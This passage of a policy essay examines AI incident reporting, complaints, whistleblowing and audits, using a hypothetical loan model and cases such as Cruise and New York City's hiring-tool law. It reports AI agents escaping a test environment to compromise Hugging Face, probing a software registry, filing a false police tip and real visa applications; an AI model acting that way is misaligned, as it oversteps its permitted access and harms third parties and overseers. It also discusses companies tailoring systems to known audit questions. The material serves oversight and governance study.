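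It is unclear whether the vendor would have to report the loan fault. Nobody died, and a loss of €2,000 is hard to call serious harm to property. But 1,000 such losses add up to €2 million, and Sidhu's group lists how to count harm that one model spreads across many people as an open problem. The remaining ground for reporting is a breach of fundamental rights. If most of the applicants with employment gaps are women who took time off to raise children, the refusals may break EU equality law. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), another law firm's summary, gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of a reportable incident. If the gaps are spread evenly across men and women and every other protected group, the fault could cause the same losses and never become reportable.

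The deadlines also share a weakness, since the clock generally starts when the company becomes aware of the problem. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up in spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A false tip matches none of California's triggers, but even if it did, a 15-day limit would have started only once Anthropic noticed. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that, in the same round of disclosures, Anthropic said a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, and looked for the real one when the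 practice form failed to load. It filed the applications in May and August, and the public learned of them in October.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident penalises it for reporting late but not for noticing late, and may even reward it for not looking. The code of practice partly addresses this by requiring companies to watch the media, research and incident databases for signs of trouble, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Authorities could go further and count the deadline from when a competent company would have noticed, though they would then have to argue about what competence requires.

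### What counts as serious

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced the incident publicly and told the AI Office. However, California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's disputed reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

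The four triggers in California's SB 53 help explain that result. Two require death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, a term the law reserves for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer. An agent can break into another company's servers without meeting any of these conditions. A month after the hack, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

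European law is broader but vaguer. In a Lawfare analysis, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. This is plausible because all four categories in the Act's definition of a serious incident describe harm that has already happened. An agent that enters a company's systems, looks around and leaves may have caused no serious harm to property. The code of practice has a separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches, which suggests that companies that signed it should report such a case anyway, but a developer that has not signed can rely on the Act's narrower wording. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on serious incidents, but it covers only high-risk systems and expressly excludes the most capable models.

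In September 2026, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. They said that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempt to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson told the news outlet Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that OpenAI also filed no report about a German-language website that its agents had used as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting its duty to report narrowly, since it reported only the gravest of the three incidents.

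It is unclear whether OpenAI broke the law. If its account of RubyGems is right, little or no harm occurred, and the Act does not clearly say how serious an incident must be. If the researchers are right, the agents attempted an attack that may have failed. OpenAI made the first judgment about which description was correct, and without the researchers nobody outside the company could have questioned it. The Commission has since asked both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In the United States, the White House told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing a process. But *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) noted at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

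GovAI's brief proposes making near misses reportable, including those during training, testing and internal use. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Sidhu's group points out that mature high-risk industries already track near misses systematically, while AI has no widely used equivalent. But a wider duty would mean more work for companies and for the officials who read the reports. A frontier developer might run millions of agent tasks a week, and if one in 10,000 went somewhat wrong, each million would produce 100 reports. An authority with a small staff could easily miss a report of the Hugging Face hack among them.

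A workable compromise might be to require a full report only for harm, and a one-line entry in a register for everything the company considered and decided not to report. The AI Office could then read the register and ask about any entry that looked wrong. In the RubyGems case, the Office would have known of OpenAI's judgment in May, assuming OpenAI had noticed the episode.

### When it pays a company to report itself

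A clear duty to report still leaves the company with a choice, because the authority may never learn what it failed to report. Let *p* be the detection probability, *F* the full fine and *R* the amount the company pays if it reports. A company that cares only about money reports when

*R* < *p* × *F*.

In the loan example, *p* is 0.18 when the logs are good, so a vendor that stays silent faces an expected fine of €900,000 (0.18 × €5 million). If the authority halves the fine for companies that report, a vendor that reports will pay €2.5 million for certain, so staying silent is much cheaper.

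Reporting would cost less than silence only if the discount exceeded 1 − *p*, or 82%. With poor logs, *p* falls to 0.02 and the discount would have to exceed 98%. A larger fine does not help, because it raises the expected cost of silence and the cost of reporting in the same proportion. If *F* doubles to €10 million, silence has an expected cost of €1.8 million and a report with a 50% discount costs €5 million.

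An authority could also change the comparison by adding a separate penalty for hiding the breach, but with a 50% discount this penalty would have to be about €8.9 million, since 0.18 × (€5 million + €8.9 million) ≈ €2.5 million. Raising *p* is more promising. If there is also an independent 40% chance that an employee reports the fault with proof, the detection probability rises to 1 − 0.82 × 0.6, or about 51%. The expected cost of silence is then slightly more than €2.5 million, so the 50% discount is just enough to make reporting cheaper.

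Large discounts for self-reporting can leave deterrence almost unchanged. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), showed that an authority can let people who report pay slightly less than the penalty they would expect from staying silent. Breaking the rule still costs about as much as before, and the authority saves the expense of finding those who report. In the example, the vendor might pay €890,000 after reporting, so testing for €300,000 would still be cheaper.

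The discount can also be too large. If reporting reduced the fine to €200,000, the vendor could save money by skipping the €300,000 of testing and reporting the fault when it appeared. The payment after reporting therefore has to be between €300,000 and €900,000. A real authority does not know either number well, and the vendor has an incentive to understate what staying silent would cost it.

Claims for damages can make reporting more expensive than silence, however large the discount on the fine. Suppose a report leads all 1,000 refused applicants to claim their €2,000, and that they would also claim if the authority uncovered the fault itself. Silence then costs 0.18 × (€5 million + €2 million) = €1.26 million, while reporting costs €2 million even if the authority waives the entire fine. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests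 safe harbours that protect companies from liability arising from what they report, and GovAI's brief recommends piloting such arrangements. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission already states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but people who have a claim can still learn of it from the report.

A safe harbour that cancelled the applicants' claims would deny them compensation because the company had been honest. It seems fairer to let them prove their case from the lender's logs but bar them from using the report itself as evidence. The vendor would then have less reason to stay silent, but it would still have some reason because it would face some claims.

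Existing law gives companies little certainty about *R*. When national authorities set a fine, the AI Act requires them to consider whether the company reported the breach, but it fixes no discount. EU cartel law is more definite, giving full immunity to the first cartel member that comes forward with enough evidence. A similar rule might suit AI supply chains. If the largest discount went to whichever of the lender, the vendor and the developer reported first, each would have to worry that another would report before it did, which would raise *p* for all of them.

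### Cruise's incomplete report

The arithmetic assumes that a company calculates. The best-documented case of a bad incident report suggests that some companies don't.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). The next day, Cruise's staff met city, state and federal officials and played them a video of the crash. They did not mention the dragging, although more than 100 Cruise employees knew of it by then. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise later hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the staff had relied on the video to show the dragging, but that a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly.

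Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full video and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November.

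| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000, with an agreement to defer prosecution |

In its agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The three fines add up to about $2.1 million, roughly 0.02% of the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer carry passengers in driverless cars in California.

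Concealment was against Cruise's own interests because it was almost certain to be detected. Cruise held a video of the whole event, several agencies were asking questions, and the victim was alive. Quinn Emanuel found no proof of a plan to deceive, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. If that is right, larger discounts would not have helped much, but a form with a question about what the vehicle did after the impact might have. The case also shows why it helps to send the same report to two recipients, since the state agency discovered the omission by talking to another authority. Under the AI Act, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, so the two can compare accounts in a similar way.

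### Complaints and whistleblowers

When a company stays silent about a broken rule or harm, people outside its management may still report it. The AI Office opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025 and had added two channels for complaints by August 2026.

| Channel | Who may use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool | Anyone | AI systems that only the AI Office supervises | No |
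| Downstream-provider channel | Companies that build AI systems on another company's general-purpose model | The model provider's breaches of Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to a provider, such as employees, contractors and shareholders | Suspected breaches of the Act | Yes, on request |

Under the limits described on the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page, the refused applicant in the loan example could not use the tool, because a national authority supervises both the lender and the vendor. The AI Office may forward a misdirected complaint if the applicant agrees, but applicants first have to work out that the system belongs to an independent vendor, which they have no reason to know.

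Complaints are a weak signal of harm that is hard to see. Suppose a lender refuses 40,000 of its 100,000 applicants, 1,000 of them wrongly, and one refused applicant in 200 complains. The authority receives 200 complaints, of which about five come from people who were wrongly refused, and those five look like the other 195. Complaints work much better when the harm is visible, as when a chatbot insults a customer or an agent deletes a company's files.

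The vendor could complain about the developer through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), since it can see whether the developer supplied the technical information that the Act requires. The vendor must give its name, though, and its product depends on the developer's model. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially, but if only a few customers could have known about a missing document, the developer can probably guess who complained. The channel therefore seems most likely to attract vendors that have already switched to another model.

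Some victims cannot use either complaints channel. If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, the company may want to complain about the model's provider. But the general tool excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, and the other channel is open only to companies that build on the model. The company can still write to the AI Office informally or tell the press, which is roughly how several of the 2026 incidents became public.

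Whistleblowers are most useful where other sources fail, because they can reveal what a company knew and when. If a manager at the vendor cancelled the €300,000 of testing to meet a launch date, no log of loan decisions would show it, but a colleague could forward an email that does. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes a secure channel that lets people report anonymously, and the EU's protection against retaliation has covered reports about the AI Act since 2 August 2026. In a small team, even an anonymous whistleblower may be easy to identify. If only three people knew about the cancelled tests, the manager would have few people to suspect.

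California's whistleblower protection is narrower. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 limited the law's main protections to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer or contractor who notices a problem may not be covered, even though the people in charge of safety are often the ones whose decisions are in question.

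### Inspection without a complaint

The AI Office can request documents from model providers and access their models for evaluation, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It does not have to wait for a report or complaint. *Article 89* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives it a general power to monitor whether providers comply, including with codes of practice they have signed.

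Inspection is better at finding frequent faults than rare ones. In the loan example, one application in 100 ends in a wrongful refusal. An inspector who draws 500 decisions at random should find about five of them, and has a 99.3% chance of drawing at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993). An error that occurs once in 100,000 decisions would appear in only 0.5% of such samples. To recognise which refusals were wrongful, the inspector would also have to rerun the files with the employment gaps removed.

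Outsiders can check compliance with some duties, such as a duty to publish a document. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, and that this may have violated SB 53. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the missing assessments included one for loss of control. Whether a missing document breaks the law depends on how clearly the law specifies who must publish what. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to carry out SB 53, describe the law's approach as trusting companies to disclose their practices while giving government the power to verify them. New York City's experience suggests that verification fails quickly when the duty is vague.

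### New York City's law on hiring tools

Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the software. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

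In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, for the audit results and notices that the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

Those 95% did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment, and the city's rules define this narrowly. A tool qualifies if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide whether their own tools qualify and need not disclose their decision. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law.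 The researchers call this "null compliance".

The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. If one in ten used one, about 39 had to publish an audit and 18 did, a rate of 46%. If half used one, the rate was 9%. The researchers could not tell which case is closer to the truth, and neither could an official looking at the same websites. The published audits may also make the tools look fairer than they are. Nearly all of them reported ratios of selection rates above 0.8, and US employment law often treats a lower ratio as a sign of discrimination. The researchers suggest that the high ratios too may reflect employers' discretion, since an employer with a bad result could stop using the tool or decide that the law did not apply.

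*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and had received two about hiring tools. The auditors placed test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, and 75% of the calls about such tools never reached the right department. Even a perfect helpline might not have brought in many more complaints, because rejected candidates rarely know that software scored their applications.

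The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. Some of these may not have been violations, since the auditors faced the same vague definition as the students. But if even half were, the department missed most of the violations at companies it had chosen to examine. More inspections of the same quality would therefore have achieved little.

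The law could have required every large employer to state publicly whether it uses a scoring tool and, if it considers the tool exempt, to say why. This would have added very little burden, and an employer that posted nothing would have been in breach. An official could have found the breach in minutes, and a false statement would have given investigators something specific to disprove.

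## Carrying out the audit

Suppose that in 2030 an analyst at the vendor tells the authority that the loan system may be refusing people because of gaps in their employment. The authority now knows where to look but has no proof. An auditor has to turn the tip into findings that can withstand a challenge from the vendor and the lender. That takes careful work as well as access, as New York City's weak inspections of hiring tools showed.

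### Fixing the rule and the question

The auditor first writes down which rule the company may have broken and which facts would show it. An auditor can find out whether the loan system refused people in 2029 whom it would have approved without the employment gap, but not whether the system is fair, because people disagree about what fairness requires.

Wrongful refusals alone do not prove a breach of the AI Act. Any system that screens 100,000 people will make some mistakes, and the Act does not outlaw all of them. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to look for foreseeable risks and test for them. So the auditor also has to ask whether the vendor tested how the system treats employment gaps, and what it did about the results. The auditor can use logs and test runs to determine whether refusals were wrongful, but can learn what the vendor knew only from documents and staff.

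An auditor who asks the wrong question can pass a faulty system. If employment gaps were equally common among men and women and in every racial group, the loan system would pass an audit like the one New York City requires for hiring tools, but still wrongly refuse 1,000 people a year.

Auditors also benefit from choosing their question before looking at the results. If an auditor compares refusal rates for 100 characteristics and treats a difference as suspicious when chance would produce it only 5% of the time, a faultless system would still set off about five false alarms. The auditor may search widely for leads, but then needs fresh records to test them.

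### What each level of access can establish

Next the auditor needs access, and much of the debate about AI audits is about how much. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. The table applies them to the loan system.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
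| Queries only ("black-box") | Submit applications and read the results | That removing an employment gap changes the result | Why it does, and whether anybody knew |
| Partial internals ("grey-box") | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible answer | Whether a refusal was a close call | How the model arrived at those probabilities |
| Full internals ("white-box") | Read the model's weights, trace its calculations and retrain it | Which internal features drive refusals, as far as current methods can tell | What the company intended |
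| Documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | Read code, training data and test reports, and question the people who wrote them | Whether the vendor cancelled its tests, and where the fault came from | How the system treats a particular applicant |

Casper's group argued that auditors who can only send queries will miss too much. Such auditors can find faults but can't prove that a system has none, because it accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. They also can't tell whether the model or a separate filter produced an answer. And a company that knows the test questions can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

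An auditor can use full access to a model's internals to argue that a fault is absent. In one of the paper's examples, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander than many harmless-looking replies would be. This test would help less with the loan system. Its model reads the applicant's employment history, so its internal activity will almost certainly reflect an employment gap whether or not the gap affects the decision.

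An auditor with the weights can also calculate which changes to an input would most disturb the output, instead of guessing. This works very well against systems that classify images. The evidence for language models was more mixed even in 2024. Casper and colleagues conceded that some query-only attacks were competitive. They also reported that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 had been built on other models with public weights, so the attackers did not need the weights of their targets. Casper and colleagues make a better case for retraining the model, which can reveal a dangerous ability that the developer has suppressed but not removed.

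*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the advantages of queries, which give direct evidence about the actual system, work on any type of model, and carry less risk than deeper access. It calls queries the minimum an audit needs and leaves open when an auditor needs more, so it differs from Casper's group mostly in emphasis.

More recent work on investigating incidents tends to support Casper's position. In August 2026, Dehghantanha and Homayoun concluded that an investigator who has only inputs and outputs can report only low-confidence findings. The investigator may have to build a surrogate, a model that imitates the original system, and study that instead. They list measuring the uncertainty of surrogate findings as an unsolved problem. However, they reached their conclusion by comparing methods. A real test of it would give several teams different levels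 of access to the same faulty system and count what each team found.

For the loan system, I expect auditors to learn far more from the documents than from the weights. They can use queries to show that the gap matters, the lender's logs to identify whom it affected, and the vendor's emails to find out who cancelled the tests.

The weights matter more for a frontier model that might help somebody build a weapon, because the auditor is looking for a harm that has not yet happened and so does not appear in any log.

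Companies object that deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper's group proposed letting auditors run any analysis through an interface that never releases the weights, or having them work in a secure room at the company. Nuclear inspection is a precedent for on-site work. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

### What the Commission can demand from a developer

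Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. Officials may inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it, and may ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission must specify in its decision what it wants, on what conditions and by when, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

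The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would track the Commission's access, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. This answers one of the objections to queries, because a developer that cannot see the test questions will find it harder to tailor its answers to them. But it also removes the developer's independent record of what the officials did. If the two sides later disagree about whether a test was run properly, the Commission's notes may be the only evidence, so it should log its work at least as carefully as it expects companies to log theirs.

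These powers cover only general-purpose models, so in the loan example they reach the developer but not the vendor or the lender.

### How many records to draw

The auditor cannot read all 100,000 decisions closely, and does not need to. Suppose a share *p* of decisions breaks the rule. One randomly drawn record is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* records are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have at least a 95% chance of finding one violation, the auditor needs

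(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln 0.05. Because ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For the loan system, *p* is 1%, so *n* must be at least 2.996 / 0.01005 ≈ 298.1, which rounds up to 299 records. When *p* is small, 3 / *p* is a good approximation.

| Share of decisions that break the rule | Records for a 95% chance | Records for a 99% chance | Reading time for the 95% sample, at ten minutes a record |
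|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 499 hours |

The size of the lender hardly matters. A bank with ten million decisions and the same error rate would need the same 299 records.

The formula holds only if the auditor recognises every violation in the sample. If half of them look like ordinary refusals, the share the auditor can detect falls to 0.5%, and the sample has to grow to 598.

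A good tip greatly reduces the number of files the auditor has to check. If the lender refuses 40,000 people a year, 1,000 of them wrongly, then 2.5% of refusals are wrongful and a random sample of 119 is enough. If all 1,000 are among the 5,000 refused applicants with an employment gap, then 20% of that group were wrongly refused and 14 files are enough. However, an auditor who narrows the search this way will probably miss any fault that the analyst did not mention.

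Finding a violation is also much easier than measuring how common violations are. A sample of 299 records should contain about three wrongful refusals, but that result is compatible with roughly 200 to 2,900 victims a year. An authority that wants to base a fine on the harm needs a larger sample. If 2,000 records contain 20 wrongful refusals, the range narrows to about 600 to 1,500.

### When the company chooses the sample or changes the system

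The arithmetic works only if every decision has the same chance of selection. Suppose the lender offers 299 records from a branch where few applicants have employment gaps and only 0.1% of decisions are wrongful refusals. The chance of finding one falls from 95% to 26%. If the lender removes the wrongful refusals first, the chance is zero however many records it hands over. The lender may also skew the sample unintentionally, since the records that are easiest to export may come from a newer system or a quieter month.

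The auditor should obtain a numbered list of all the lender's decisions, check it against the credit bureau's count of enquiries, and then draw random numbers to select cases. It is better still to draw applicants from the bureau's list and look for each one in the lender's log, because a deleted record then shows up as a gap. If the random numbers come from a public source, such as a lottery draw held after the lender has handed over its list, neither side can accuse the other of picking convenient cases.

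However good the sample of old decisions, the auditor needs to test the version of the system that made them. The vendor may have fixed the fault since then, or the developer may have updated the underlying model, so tests of the current system can reveal little about earlier refusals. The auditor can check the version by feeding in a few hundred logged applications. If the system now approves many people whom the log shows as refused, and random variation can't account for the difference, somebody has supplied the wrong version or changed something in the setup around it.

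If no copy of the old version survives, the auditor can still use the logs to find a pattern in the refusals, but can't rerun the refused requests to find out what caused it. The audit report should state this limit.

### Testing, hearing the company and reporting

Suppose the auditor draws 2,000 decisions at random and finds 100 refused applicants with employment gaps. The auditor runs each applicant's file through the system 50 times unchanged and 50 times with the gap removed, 10,000 runs in all, and flags the files where removing the gap turns most refusals into approvals.

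To remove an employment gap from an application, the auditor has to put something in its place. An invented job with an invented salary could change the result by itself, so it is safer to extend the previous job and leave the applicant's total income alone. As a control, the auditor can also change something that should not matter, such as the spelling of a street name. If that turns as many refusals into approvals as removing the gap does, the gap is not the explanation. These precautions matter because explanations drawn from queries alone are often wrong about what caused a decision, as Casper and colleagues warned.

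Suppose the test flags 26 files. The auditor sends them to the lender and the vendor before drawing conclusions. The lender shows that in six cases a loan officer had found an undeclared debt and would have refused the applicant anyway. The auditor checks these explanations against records from the time, accepts them, and is left with 20 files. The auditor should scrutinize a company's explanation as closely as the accusation, since the lender has had weeks to look for reasons that nobody considered when the decision was made. The company should be able to correct facts at this stage but not rewrite the findings. Its formal right of reply comes later, if the authority proposes a fine.

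The auditor can then estimate that 1% of decisions were wrongful, affecting between about 600 and 1,500 people a year. The report should also record which version the auditor tested, who drew the sample, which documents the vendor withheld and which explanations the auditor rejected. Casper's group wanted auditors to disclose their access and methods because finding no fault after a week of queries is a much weaker result than finding none after a month with the code and the staff. An auditor who finds no violations in 299 random records can report with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of decisions break the rule. There could still be almost 1,000 victims, so it would be wrong to write that the system complies.

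### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

All of this assumes that the auditor wants to find the fault. In many industries the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire an auditor to measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. The rules barred audit firms from serving a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

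Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
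- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

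About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. That fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as one package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They also cautioned that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. AI auditors face the same conflict of interest, because an AI vendor can switch auditors after a harsh report just as a textile plant can. Some of the remedies apply to AI better than others.

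Repeat checks would suit the loan system well. A second auditor could rerun the same 2,000 files and compare results, much as the engineers remeasured the same chimney. Repeat checks would suit a frontier developer's safety plan less well, because two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a risk assessment was adequate, and nobody has a correct answer to check them against. Paying auditors for accuracy is difficult for the same reason. Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a handful of organisations could credibly examine a frontier model, and most of them have worked with the developers before.

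### Independence rules in the EU and Illinois

Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its law, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the EU regulation, the Commission instead appoints experts to work on its behalf for a particular evaluation.

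| | EU experts | Illinois auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The Commission, through an open call, a standing list, its scientific panel or public procurement | The developer |
| When they work | When the Commission decides to evaluate a model | Every year |
| Ties to the company | The Commission must weigh shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, apart from the fee |
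| Pay | Not covered by the independence rules | The developer pays, but the fee cannot depend on the result |
| Access | Up to everything the developer's employees can reach | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents |
| What they check | Whatever the Commission's evaluation concerns | Whether the developer complied with the law, including its own published safety plan |

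The Illinois rules on pay forbid a developer to pay an auditor extra for a good report, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary of the bill. The developer can still hire a different auditor the next year under these rules, and that threat corrupted the audits in Gujarat. Wilson Sonsini is the source for the Illinois rules on access.

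An auditor might resist that threat if it had more to lose by giving in. Suppose a client is worth €50,000 a year, a regulator repeats one audit in five, and an auditor caught lying loses a licence worth €500,000 in future fees. A false report then costs the auditor €100,000 on average, twice what it saves by keeping the client. But CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* notes that Illinois has created no licence, registry or disciplinary board for these auditors. They must show competence and follow accepted auditing standards, but a dishonest one mainly risks its reputation. According to DLA Piper (2026), a draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers.

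The EU's approach avoids most of the problem because a developer can neither hire nor dismiss the expert. The developer can object to an appointment, and the Commission may end one if there is serious doubt about the expert's independence. The 12-month rule could exclude some of the people who know most about testing frontier models, since they have often worked under contract for the companies that make them. The regulation requires the Commission to consider such contracts but not to exclude everyone who has had one, so the rule's effect will depend largely on how strictly officials apply it.

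Illinois has one clear advantage in that its audits happen every year, whether or not anybody suspects a problem, while the Commission may evaluate a particular model rarely or never.

### Six days at OpenAI

An inquiry in the summer of 2026 illustrates how independent an auditor can be without a legal right of entry. After OpenAI's models compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure in July, OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to examine the incident. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

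METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The inquiry's scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's planned remedies, and whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern.

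METR was free to publish the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report, and removed some context about how the main model was trained. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. These terms were better than those of a year earlier, when METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for another model under a nondisclosure agreement and needed the company's approval to publish.

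Shortly before the inquiry began, METR set out what a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's actual access fell short of this in important ways.

| What METR wanted for a full investigation | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the model behind about 95% of the agents; OpenAI said that it had deactivated this model and that its own researchers could not use it either |
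| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the relevant activity by METR's estimate |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

The transcripts show the danger of letting the company choose the sample. METR first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI used a simpler, broader search and supplied another 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first batch. METR then drew 100 messages at random from a separate record and looked for the source of each in the transcripts, much as an auditor might trace the credit bureau's enquiries to the lender's log. It used the results to estimate how much the transcripts covered.

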